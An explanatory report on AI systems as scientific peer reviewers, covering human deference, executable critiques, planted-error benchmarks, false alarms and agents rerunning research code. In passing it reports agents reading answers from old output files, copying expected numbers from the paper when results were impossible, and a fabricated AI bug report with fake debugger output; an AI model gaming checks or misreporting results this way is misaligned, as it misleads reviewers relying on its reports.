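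AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers describe their checks of that work as small. Gains over people alone also tended to be larger in smaller experiments, so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, but this comes from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

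A strong model can add little when people do not use it well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial in which the median diagnostic score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Similarly, a model reviewer's high detection rate is of limited use if referees ignore its correct critiques.

### When help outweighs the loss

Simple arithmetic shows how much searching people can give up before a model does more harm than good. Let h be the share of errors that a person finds alone, and m the share that the model finds. The person keeps a share k of the model's correct flags and finds a share h′ of the errors that the model did not flag. Together they find

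mk + (1 − m)h′

of all the errors. The model helps if this is greater than h, which means that

h′ > (h − mk) / (1 − m).

Suppose the person finds half of the errors alone, so h = 0.5, and keeps every correct flag, so k = 1. If the model finds 42% of the errors, the pair finds more than the person alone as long as h′, the person's detection rate on unflagged errors, exceeds 0.08 / 0.58, or about 0.14. That rate could therefore fall from 50% to 15% and the pair would still do slightly better. If the model finds 72%, the pair does better even if the person stops searching and h′ = 0.

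The result depends heavily on k. When the person wrongly dismisses three in ten correct flags, the weaker model helps only if h′ is above about 0.36. If the person stops searching, the pair finds 50.4% of the errors with the stronger model, barely more than before.

The effect of a model reviewer also depends on whether a referee works alone or on a panel. Three referees who each find 30% of the errors, independently of one another, together find 66%. If one of them worked alone with a model that finds 42% and kept its correct flags, that referee would find more errors than before, even without searching further. But if all three used the model, each would still have to find about 16% of the errors it missed, independently of the others, for the panel to match its original 66%.

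Using one value of h for every error also ignores the possibility that people may be especially good at finding the errors that the model misses. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the AI flagged 26 of the 40 cancers in the set. On the other 14, the readers' detection rate fell by 32 percentage points, which lowers the rate across all 40 by about 11 points. To make up for that, readers would have to find at least 17 points more of the flagged cancers with the AI than without it. If they already found more than 83% of the flagged cancers without the AI, even finding all of them with it would not be enough. This calculation treats medians as averages, and the researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the AI missed. Such cases may be rarer in ordinary screening, which would make the overall loss smaller.

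Model reviewers can also do little to weaken human checking for flaws that people rarely catch. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

The calculation treats h′ as fixed, but h′ may fall as the model improves. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, also cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters given a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect version. A better model also leaves fewer errors to find. Out of 100 errors, the model that flags 42% leaves 58 and the model that flags 72% leaves 28, so an hour of searching finds fewer errors and a busy referee has more reason to skip the search.

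Suppose that referees with the 72% model do stop checking for themselves. They now catch 72 errors out of 100, up from 50. But if people were equally good at finding every kind of error, referees who kept checking would have caught 14 of the 28 that the model missed. Those 14 will be the kinds of error that models tend to miss, perhaps including those that models make in their own research. A stronger model therefore reduces the risk that referees catch fewer errors overall, but the errors it misses still go unchecked.

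## The view that only critiques with checkable evidence should count

Supporters of a third position accept that model reviewers find real errors and also that people defer to them too readily. They would count a model's critique only if it comes with whatever a person needs to confirm or reject it with little effort. In the classifier example, a warning that the test data might overlap with the training data would count only if it came with evidence such as a short script that prints the overlapping items.

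Much of the thinking behind this view comes from software security. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes plausible but wrong bug reports as an "asymmetric cost" because anyone can prompt a model to find a fault in a program, but answering the report takes a lot of time and effort. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* therefore requires AI assistants that find a non-trivial bug to try to write a reproducer (a small program or set of steps that triggers the bug) and to stop if the finding then looks wrong. Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes something similar for computational research. Authors would submit their code with a short list of claims, and the conference's system would run the code before referees judged the results.

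### Why the cost of checking matters

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) gives the theory behind this position, which is that an AI's explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. If it explains which features of the maze influenced its answer, the person must still trust it or solve the maze themselves, but if it draws the path, they can check the answer by following the line.

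Fok compared 29 tasks from published experiments. In the five tasks where the AI's explanation let people check its answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok sorted the tasks after the results were public, so the pattern may be clearer than it would be in a new experiment.

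An adviser whose answers are easy to check can help even if it is usually wrong. Fok imagines a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that classifies 10% correctly, where the person can always tell whether the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the rest alone, which raises accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

That calculation leaves out the time spent checking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, include it in the formula they used to think about OpenAI's code reviewer. The value of a critique is

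P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a critique has an even chance of being right, saves an hour if it is, and causes ten minutes of needless correspondence if it is not. If a referee needs 45 minutes to check it by reading, the referee loses 20 minutes on average (30 − 45 − 5). If the critique comes with a script that takes five minutes to read and run, the referee gains 20 minutes on average (30 − 5 − 5).

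In the previous section's arithmetic, quick checks should raise k, the share of a model's correct flags that a person keeps. They do not directly raise h′, the rate at which the person finds errors that the model did not flag, though the person could use the time saved to look for them.

### A ladder of evidence

Critiques can carry more or less evidence. The table shows six versions of the criticism in the classifier example, with invented numbers.

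| Evidence | What the critique contains | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | A statement that the test data may be contaminated | Look for the fault from scratch |
| Quoted passage | The sentence in which the team reports removing duplicates, which doesn't give the stage at which they did so | Find out when they removed them |
| Quoted code | The lines that split the data and only then remove duplicates within each part | Work out whether any copies ended up on both sides |
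| Calculation | 8,000 training items plus 2,000 test items make 10,000, but the paper reports only 9,688 distinct items, so 312 are in both sets | Check the arithmetic and the three inputs |
| Failing test | A script that should find no shared items and finds 312 | Run it and confirm that the items are real copies |
| Rerun with a changed result | The accuracy recomputed without the 312 items | Run it and confirm that nothing else changed |

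A reviewer can quote a passage without understanding it. The models Kim and colleagues tested had to support every critique with quotations, but about one in six critiques was still wrong or unclear.

Not every critique needs the strongest kind of evidence. If a paper misstates what an earlier study found, the relevant passage from that study is enough to show the error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that matches the check to the claim. It retrieves and reads cited papers, tests equations with computer algebra, checks that physical units agree, and writes Python code to verify numbers.

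Models that can run code do not necessarily do so often. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave code-reviewing agents a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software to experiment in. The agents spent most of their turns reading and searching. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, ran code in 9.7% of its turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.9%. Some agents accepted misleading descriptions of what the code did. A conference that wanted failing tests would probably have to require them.

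### The parts of an executable critique

An executable critique is a criticism that comes with code, a test or a calculation that anyone can run to see whether the fault is real. It begins with a specific claim and a location, such as a line of code or a cell in a table. Both are necessary because two reviewers can object to different things in the same figure. The reviewer then provides the script with the data and software versions it needs, the output to expect if the paper is right, and the output the script produced. Finally, the reviewer states how the fault affects the paper's headline result, which is its main finding.

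Security teams already ask for most of these parts. The Linux kernel document *Security bugs* requires the affected versions, a description of the problem, any special conditions, and a reproducer that triggers the fault and confirms that it happened. The maintainers refuse reproducers supplied only as compiled programs. When Anthropic reported bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, Mozilla's team said that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches helped it trust the reports. A Mozilla researcher also encouraged Anthropic to send its remaining findings in bulk, without having a person validate each one first. With the evidence supplied, Mozilla could quickly do much of the checking that Anthropic would otherwise have done.

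Security reports have no exact counterpart to a fault's effect on the headline result. A security bug can be worth fixing wherever it is, but a real fault in an experiment may not change the conclusion.

### A solver that fails on a singular matrix

Kim and colleagues print a real critique that comes close to this form. The paper under review described a method for simulating how molecules move. It approximates a molecule's quantum state by combining states already computed for other arrangements of the atoms, called training states. To do so, it solves the generalized eigenvalue problem

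Hc = ESc,

where H describes the energies, S records how much the training states overlap, E is the energy to find, and c holds the weights of the training states.

The method adds training states as it runs, and some may be nearly the same. For two states with overlap s, the matrix S has eigenvalues 1 + s and 1 − s. As the states become more alike, s approaches 1 and the smaller eigenvalue approaches zero. At zero, the matrix is singular and the standard solver can't solve the problem.

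The model reviewer quoted the paper's description of this step, the line of code that passes S unchanged to a solver from SciPy, a library of scientific software, and SciPy's warning that the solver fails unless the matrix is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. It then ran the solver on a singular matrix and got an error. It asked the authors either to guard against such matrices or to report how close their own runs came to one.

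The test shows that the weakness exists, but not that it affected any published result. A crash would have stopped the simulation, and the authors would have noticed. Nearly singular matrices are a greater threat to the published numbers, because the solver may return an answer with large rounding errors. The reviewer could have provided stronger evidence by measuring S throughout the paper's own simulations. The critique describes the run without including the script, though a programmer could rebuild it in a few lines with a two-by-two matrix of ones.

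### Shared test items: an invented example

Suppose the team with the classifier reports 94.0% accuracy on 2,000 test items, against 93.2% for an older, simpler model, and concludes that the new model is better. A model reviewer claims that the training and test sets share items, and points to the line of code that removes duplicates only after the split. The reviewer's script compares the text of every test item with the training set. The paper describes the sets as separate, so the script should find no matches. It finds 312, and recomputes both models' accuracy without them.

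| Model | Correct on all 2,000 | Correct on the 312 shared | Correct on the other 1,688 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,880 (94.0%) | 310 (99.4%) | 1,570 (93.0%) |
| Older | 1,864 (93.2%) | 290 (92.9%) | 1,574 (93.2%) |

Removing the 312 contaminated items, almost a sixth of the test set, lowers the new model's accuracy by only one percentage point. The drop could not have been much larger, because even if the model had classified all 312 correctly, it would still have scored 92.9% on the rest. The effect on the conclusion is much greater. The new model's lead of 16 items becomes a deficit of four, which is too small to show that either model is better. If the reviewer had reported only the count of 312, the reader could not have known whether the contamination invalidated the conclusion.

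The script uses saved predictions, so nobody has to retrain the models. It finds only identical text and would miss reworded copies, so 312 is a minimum.

### Tests that miss the point or mislead

A script can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. Suppose the items are short messages to a shop, and 200 of the matches are different customers asking "Where is my order?" These are separate records with the same wording, and a classifier in daily use will receive the same question again. Removing them would make the test harder than the real task.

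The system in *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) guards against some mistakes of this kind. It runs a paper's code to check its claims, and accepts a result as evidence only if the dataset, metric and model match those in the claim. It may repair file paths and missing software, but may not alter the experiment, and it logs every repair. To test a paper on generating 3D city scenes from text, the system entered "university campus" and then "industrial district" for the same scene. Both times, the paper's program passed the same description to the component that draws the scene, which is good reason to doubt that the text controls the result.

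These conditions are hard to meet. Of 28 papers with code, 14 had at least one completed experiment, and only eight had valid evidence about at least one claim. Matching the dataset, metric and model also would not have caught the mistake about the customers. The reader still has to understand the script, which is feasible if it is ten lines long but perhaps not if it is 500.

Code and output can also make a bad critique look trustworthy. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report sent in May 2025 to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The debugger output was fake, and the function named in the report did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, admitted to wasting "far too much time" on it. Fok cites experiments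 in which people trusted an AI more simply because it gave an explanation. In one of them, trust rose whatever the explanation's quality.

The best reply is to have the journal or conference rerun every script and show readers only the output from those reruns. Chen's proposal includes something close to this, with a log of the commands, software versions and random seeds. Rerunning would expose an invented debugger session, but it would also make a real result that the model has misinterpreted look official.

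A strict filter might also make automation bias worse. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. If the filter removes every suspicion that lacks a test, more reviews will look clean.

### Critiques that have no test

The most serious objection is that a script cannot demonstrate every fault. A trial may lack a control group, a questionnaire may measure the wrong thing, or an earlier paper may already contain the main idea. A rule that admits only executable critiques could exclude critiques of these faults while accepting one about a rounding error in a table.

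The Linux kernel's maintainers can apply a strict rule because they don't count an issue as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it, reasoning that nobody can exploit it either. Science has no equivalent definition. A trial with biased randomisation is bad even if every number in it can be reproduced.

A strict rule would also reward secrecy, since authors who withheld their code and data would avoid most tests. Chen addresses this by making authors supply evidence for each claim. In an invented example, a team claims that its method for scheduling network traffic works on real 5G networks, but submits only simulations. The system marks the claim "Unsupported" without requiring a reviewer to prove it false.

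With a little work, a reviewer can turn some criticisms of a study's design into code that others can run. Suppose a study selects people whose blood pressure reads above 145, gives them a drug, and finds lower readings a month later, with no control group. A reviewer can simulate a drug that does nothing. If people's true pressures average 130 with a standard deviation of 10, and each reading has a random error with the same standard deviation, the selected group's average still falls by about 11 points, because many of them were selected on a first reading that happened to be too high. The authors can then dispute specific assumptions. A reviewer who says an idea isn't new can quote the passage in the earlier paper that contains it.

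The *FactReview* system offers a starting point for handling the criticisms that remain. It labels a claim "Flawed" if no reasonable explanation from the authors could resolve the problem, "Questioned" if one might, and "Unverified" if the evidence is too thin to judge. A rule for untestable critiques could work similarly. The model would have to state that it has no test and explain why, much as Linux kernel documentation requires an assistant to disclose that it could not produce a reproducer. It would also have to quote the relevant part of the paper, explain how the fault could change the conclusion, and name the evidence that would settle the matter. The referee would then receive the critique as a question, and it would count against the paper only if the referee agreed with it and took responsibility for it.

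The list of critiques should start with those that would most damage the conclusion if true, whether or not they come with a test. Otherwise, a referee with only an hour may settle ten small points with scripts and never get to the critique about a missing control group.

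## How many errors do model reviewers find, and how many do they invent?

In the best results of 2026, model reviewers found about seven in ten of the known errors in a paper or program. In the few studies where people checked the critiques one by one, about one in six was wrong. The two figures mostly come from different studies, and a reviewer that finds more errors usually also produces more critiques to check.

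### How researchers plant errors

Most detection rates come from planted errors. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) started with 74 papers from eight fields, ranging from computational complexity to genomics. A program marked places where an error could go, such as an equation, a claim or the description of an experiment. A language model then rewrote some of these passages and explained why each new version was wrong. Another program removed edits that broke the document, and a second model removed edits that looked like typos or were not really errors. A reviewer gets credit for an error if one of its critiques quotes the altered passage and a model confirms that the critique describes the same fault.

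Some of the planted errors that passed the filters were flawed. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous. Even a perfect reviewer might therefore score well below 100%.

Other flaws make the test too easy. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in papers from five AI conferences. People who read 50 of the contradictions said that 34% did not follow coherently from the surrounding sentences. A model could report such a passage because it reads awkwardly, without understanding the science. Nguyen and colleagues also worry that a model asked to invent mistakes may invent the kind that models notice.

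The same model can also score differently on two tests because one contains more errors in minor details. Teo and colleagues mapped how the statements in each paper support its main claims, and planted contradictions at different distances from those claims. The review systems found fewer of the contradictions that were further away.

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues also run the reviewer on clean papers.

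### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak drew up a list of 62 types of error in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to conclusions that generalise too far, and planted ten errors in each of ten papers. The table shows seven of the 11 systems and settings reported. The last column is the number of critiques per planted error caught.

| System | Run in 2026 | Errors caught, of 100 | Critiques | Critiques per error caught |
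|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine | June | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Litvak warns against reading much into differences of a few errors, but the gap between the best and worst systems is too large to dismiss. Reviewer3 and Refine are commercial services. Refine cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5, and caught fewer errors than GPT-5.5 did, but it caught the most errors that no other system found. Refine was among the best at finding faults in design and statistics, and among the weakest at finding problems with causal claims and incomplete reporting.

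Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining different models found many more. The general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and adding the two commercial services raised the total to 93. To find those 93, an editor would have to read 3,641 critiques across the 11 sets of reviews, or 364 a paper, including duplicates.

No human referees read the altered papers, so the *BMJ* reviewers' rate of about a third is only a rough comparison.

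### What a reader has to get through

GPT-5.5's 512 critiques average about 51 per paper, and about seven of those point to planted errors. A referee who spent five minutes on each critique would need more than four hours per paper.

Nobody checked the remaining 441 critiques, so GPT-5.5's precision could be anywhere from about 14% to 100%. "Seven critiques per error" therefore measures how much a person has to read to find the planted errors, not how many errors the model invented.

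As the list of critiques grows, people also have to read more of them for each additional error caught. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught 19 more errors than Claude Opus 4.8 but wrote 285 more critiques, or 15 for each additional error. Writing more critiques doesn't guarantee catching more errors, since GPT-5.5 without reasoning wrote the most critiques but caught five fewer errors than it did with high reasoning.

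Readers have to check more passages for each real error when a paper contains fewer errors. In the *FLAWS* test, which planted one error in each paper, GPT-5 listed an average of 8.5 suspicious passages per paper and found 39.1% of the planted errors, so a reader would have to check about 22 passages for each one found. The older model and harder errors explain part of the difference from Litvak's test, but much of it would remain for any model that always returns a list of suspicious passages.

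### Errors of omission

Seven of Litvak's errors, all omissions, were missed by every system. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the information about preregistration (filing a study's plan before collecting the data) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors measured many things and published only what worked.

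Litvak connects this failure to *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer programs. *AbsenceBench* scored the answers with F1, which combines detection rate and precision, so that a model could not score well by copying out the whole original.

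The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. No model exceeded 40% on the program changes. Three of the models also tried the reverse task, finding lines that Fu and colleagues had inserted. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on program changes, so document length was not the problem.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the operation by which a language model weighs pieces of its input against one another. The model can weigh an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no text to weigh. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker shows where to look and would make the task easier for anyone.

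*AbsenceBench* is an imperfect guide to peer review. It tested models from 2025 or earlier, and an ordinary file-comparison program would solve its task perfectly. Litvak's systems were not given the original papers, so detecting the missing statement about measures required knowing that a psychology paper should contain one.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to this. Doctors increasingly use AI to draft notes of consultations, and a second model then checks the draft against the transcript. The study used pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the checking model gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the model scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63%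 when it was an omission.

In practice a checker has only one note to judge, and the results were worse in that setting. In two of the setups, the model reviewer answered yes or no to whether the note was both accurate and complete. These setups flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the perfect notes, so a flag was only weak evidence of an omission.

The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of perfect notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. The list replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with many small questions about whether a particular fact is there. A model reviewing research papers could work through a checklist of what such papers should report in the same way, but it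 would have no equivalent of the transcript, and a general checklist would not include a failed experiment that the authors left out.

The original eight setups used one family of models with reasoning switched off, which may have hurt their performance. Two of the setups showed the same gap when rerun with a model from another family. Newer models still have this problem with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on photographs from which an essential part of an object had been removed. For 39.6 to 70.1% of the altered images, the models correctly answered that the part was not visible, while three people did so 97.6% of the time.

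People's advantage with pictures may not extend to papers. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of other errors. In the study of randomised trials described earlier, referees found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. Model reviewers are clearly weak at spotting omissions, but there is little reason to expect a hurried referee to catch what they miss.

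### Why detection rates run from 12% to 72%

Nguyen and colleagues tested papers from different fields than Litvak's and got almost the same best score. Their strongest combination, GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, found 71.6% of the planted errors in a subset of 24 papers. OpenAIReview is a free program that goes through a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims. GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found 59.8%. Reviewer3, the lowest scorer in Litvak's test, found 26.5%, though it returns only a handful of priority comments and does not try to list everything.

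OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85.2% of errors in experimental design and analysis, such as reversed cause and effect, but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign. The running summary hardly helped with the mathematical changes, since the single prompt found 45.8% of them. People who rely on a model to check the algebra while they think about the design may be dividing the work the wrong way round, at least with these systems.

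GPT-5's much lower result of 39.1% comes from a test that Xi and colleagues built to be hard. After a model had planted an error, they gave the altered paper to a fresh copy of the same model and discarded the error if the copy found it. By the end, only 5% of the errors written by GPT-5 and 32% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro were left. GPT-5 then found 44.0% of Gemini's remaining errors and 30.9% of its own, which another copy of it had already missed. These rates would probably be higher on an ordinary mixture of errors.

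Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports the lowest detection rates. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 conference papers containing 145 planted errors and found 12.1% of them. Difficulty does not explain the low rate. In one planted error, the text claims a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still report 2.25. Neither model noticed any case where the text reversed a trend, such as saying accuracy got worse with depth when the tables showed it improving.

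Adding a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper, for instance by comparing numbers in the abstract with the tables, nearly doubled detection, to 22.2%. Supplying the figures along with the text lowered detection under the ordinary prompt, with Qwen's rate falling from 11% to 6%.

Alharbi did not report whether the instruction also produced more false alarms, but it could have. When Fox and colleagues had a model look for errors in medical texts, telling it to check for completeness as well raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%, and the model was no better at telling good texts from bad. Alharbi counted an error as found only when the review gave its location and nature, so a greater tendency to report errors probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

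Instructions of this kind may matter less for newer models. Yang and colleagues asked code-reviewing agents for more comprehensive reviews. The share of bugs found within the first five critiques rose by about five percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not rise for Claude Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews.

All these scores come from older models. Alharbi published in August 2026 but tested Pixtral-Large, from 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025, so the 12.1% is very weak evidence about a current model. GPT-5, the best model in *FLAWS*, has had several successors, as has GPT-5.5, which scored highest in the mid-2026 studies by Litvak and by Nguyen and colleagues. Models' failure to catch omissions is better supported than any particular percentage, because it recurs in models released more than a year apart.

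### False alarms in published papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision of a checker built on GPT-5. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated tables and broken steps in proofs, and ignored novelty and experimental design. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second copy tried to remove false alarms.

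The researchers reviewed all 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. In one paper, the authors wrote that they had trained on the first 15 million of a dataset's 30 million pairs. GPT-5 flagged the dataset's size as wrong and put it at only about 0.3 million pairs. It had no search tool, so it must have learned the figure in training.

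Most of the confirmed mistakes were small, but the researchers considered 86 of them potentially substantive, meaning that they might change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. On average, the checker reported about five mistakes per paper in this sample, of which four were real and one or two were potentially substantive. Other papers would probably have fewer substantive mistakes, because Bianchi and colleagues picked these 60 from papers in which the checker had already reported at least one.

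The checker also missed many mistakes, finding only 60% of the 90 that the researchers planted in copies of five of their own papers. Across 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, it reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If its precision and detection rate were the same everywhere, the true average would be about 6.5 (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6). It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so readers learn almost nothing about a paper from the mere fact that a model found something wrong with it. The papers that other benchmarks treat as clean are therefore rarely free of mistakes.

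Other studies found similar rates of wrong critiques. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues judged 14 to 18% of the models' critiques wrong or unclear. Nguyen and colleagues opened OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to the public and recorded 690 votes on its comments, 407 of them favourable. They used a model to infer the likely reason for each unfavourable vote and attributed 109, or 16% of all votes, to false alarms. However, users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, possibly the ones that pleased or annoyed them most.

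Applying these rates to Litvak's results would be a mistake, because GPT-5.5 wrote 51 critiques for each of Litvak's papers. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five a paper, and Bianchi's checker averaged about five after discarding the doubtful ones. A model that writes 51 critiques will probably include weaker ones, so its share of false alarms could be much higher than one in six. Good papers also receive many comments. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of 16 comments on the first ten pages of papers that had awards, many citations or high scores, and 22 on weaker ones.

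When the two open models in Alharbi's test were given only a paper's text, half of their reviews described figures the models had never received. A referee could catch this by opening the paper, but would need to know that the model had only the text to realise how little the comment was worth.

### Errors that nobody planted

Real errors are less artificial than planted ones, but researchers can only test models on errors that somebody has already found. Jayaram and colleagues used 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science that contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors when given each paper once. The sample is small, and a model's training data may have included some of these papers or the reasons for their retraction.

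The largest test on real errors is CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues built from the histories of 98 public software projects. Programmers change a shared program by submitting a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues review before merging. Half of the 1,000 tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught at that stage, and the other half contain a bug that reviewers missed and somebody later reported and fixed. The agent receives the program as it stood at the time, without being told that there is a bug, and lists its critiques in order of severity.

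Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five critiques, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The rate for missed bugs is more useful than the overall rate to anyone deciding whether to add a model to human review.

Much of the improvement came from longer reviews. Opus 4.6 wrote about two critiques for each pull request and Opus 5 wrote about six. If only the first critique counts, the average detection rate rose from 36.2% to 42.3%, a gain of six percentage points instead of 24. The additional bugs that Opus 5 found are real, but a programmer who reads only the top of each review would see little of the improvement. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the other critiques were correct.

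They also calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, though this figure doesn't come from a trial of people working with an agent. The set of bugs was built so that people had caught half of them, and the agent found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. They assume that people working with an agent would still find everything they found before.

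On 800 further tasks from two private repositories at a large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the edited lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider program or evidence from running it. This difference in how many bugs were visible explains about a fifth of the drop in performance. Training may explain some of the remainder, since the models have probably seen much of the public code and certainly had not seen the private code. Unpublished research code is usually far smaller than these repositories, but it is just as new to the model.

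When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across the six strongest models, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and critiqued it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In about a quarter of the runs, the review discussed the faulty file but missed the bug, and a person reading it could easily conclude that the file had been checked. In one case, Opus 5 took the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

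## Can models rerun an experiment and tell when the code and the paper disagree?

The best agents can now run a paper's own code and reproduce the published numbers almost every time, if the code works. They are less reliable at noticing when the code differs from what the paper describes, and they often fail to rebuild an experiment when the authors released no code. Agents can also test whether a finding holds up under other reasonable analyses, but experts have checked very few of their verdicts.

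### Running the authors' code

The agent starts with a folder of code and data, which usually includes a README file of instructions. It works out which script produces the result, installs the software the script needs, runs it, repairs whatever crashes, and reads the number from the output. Most of the work is mundane, such as fixing scripts that point to folders on the author's laptop or need a version of a library that no longer installs.

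When CORE-Bench, the best-known test of this work, appeared in 2024, the best agent solved 19% of its hardest tasks (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*). Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues have since corrected the test, because agents could solve 20 of the tasks by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from old output files (2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*). On the corrected version, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, and several setups of OpenAI's models solved 38.

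The software around the model can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks with CORE-Agent, the software that came with the benchmark, and 94.9% with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Older scores are therefore a poor guide to what the models could do. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 26.7% with CORE-Agent, but the model scored 84.6% with Codex on the corrected tasks.

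In one failed run, the data links were broken. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from the wrong experimental condition. If it had picked the right figure, anyone who checked only the answer would have counted the run as a success. The agents' reported confidence doesn't help a reader decide which runs to inspect. Five agents that succeeded 93% of the time reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

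Alizadeh and colleagues built a larger test from 54 social science papers, with 221 results to reproduce. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right, and every result right for 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse, largely because it could not repair as many broken scripts. It got 62.1% of the results right, and every result right for 35.8% of the papers.

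High scores on these tests show that an agent can get a working program to run, but not that it would notice if the output differed from the published number, because the tests contain almost no such cases. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results they had reproduced by hand, apart from ten tasks with missing data or code. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for selection bias because it draws on CodeOcean, a site for code that already runs.

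The ten impossible tasks gave the most useful result for anyone who wants an independent check. When the agents had only the code and data, both recognised every task as impossible. When they also had the paper, Claude Code recognised only 63.3% and Codex 90%, and in the other cases they tended to take the expected number from the paper. When a further prompt told them to look for defensible analyses that "most closely align" with the published ones, Codex fell to 60%, while Claude Code scored 70%, about the same as with the paper alone. Ten tasks are few, but a journal could still take the precaution of giving the agent the code without the paper and comparing the numbers afterwards. On the full set of tasks, withholding the paper made Claude Code only about one percentage point less accurate.

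REPRO-Bench is closer to what a reviewer needs, because it includes papers with both strong and weak reproducibility. The agent reads a paper, runs its code, and scores the reproducibility of the main findings from 1 to 4. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports that the best of the benchmark's original agents reached 36.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. Those agents were built on older, general-purpose tools, so current agents may score higher.

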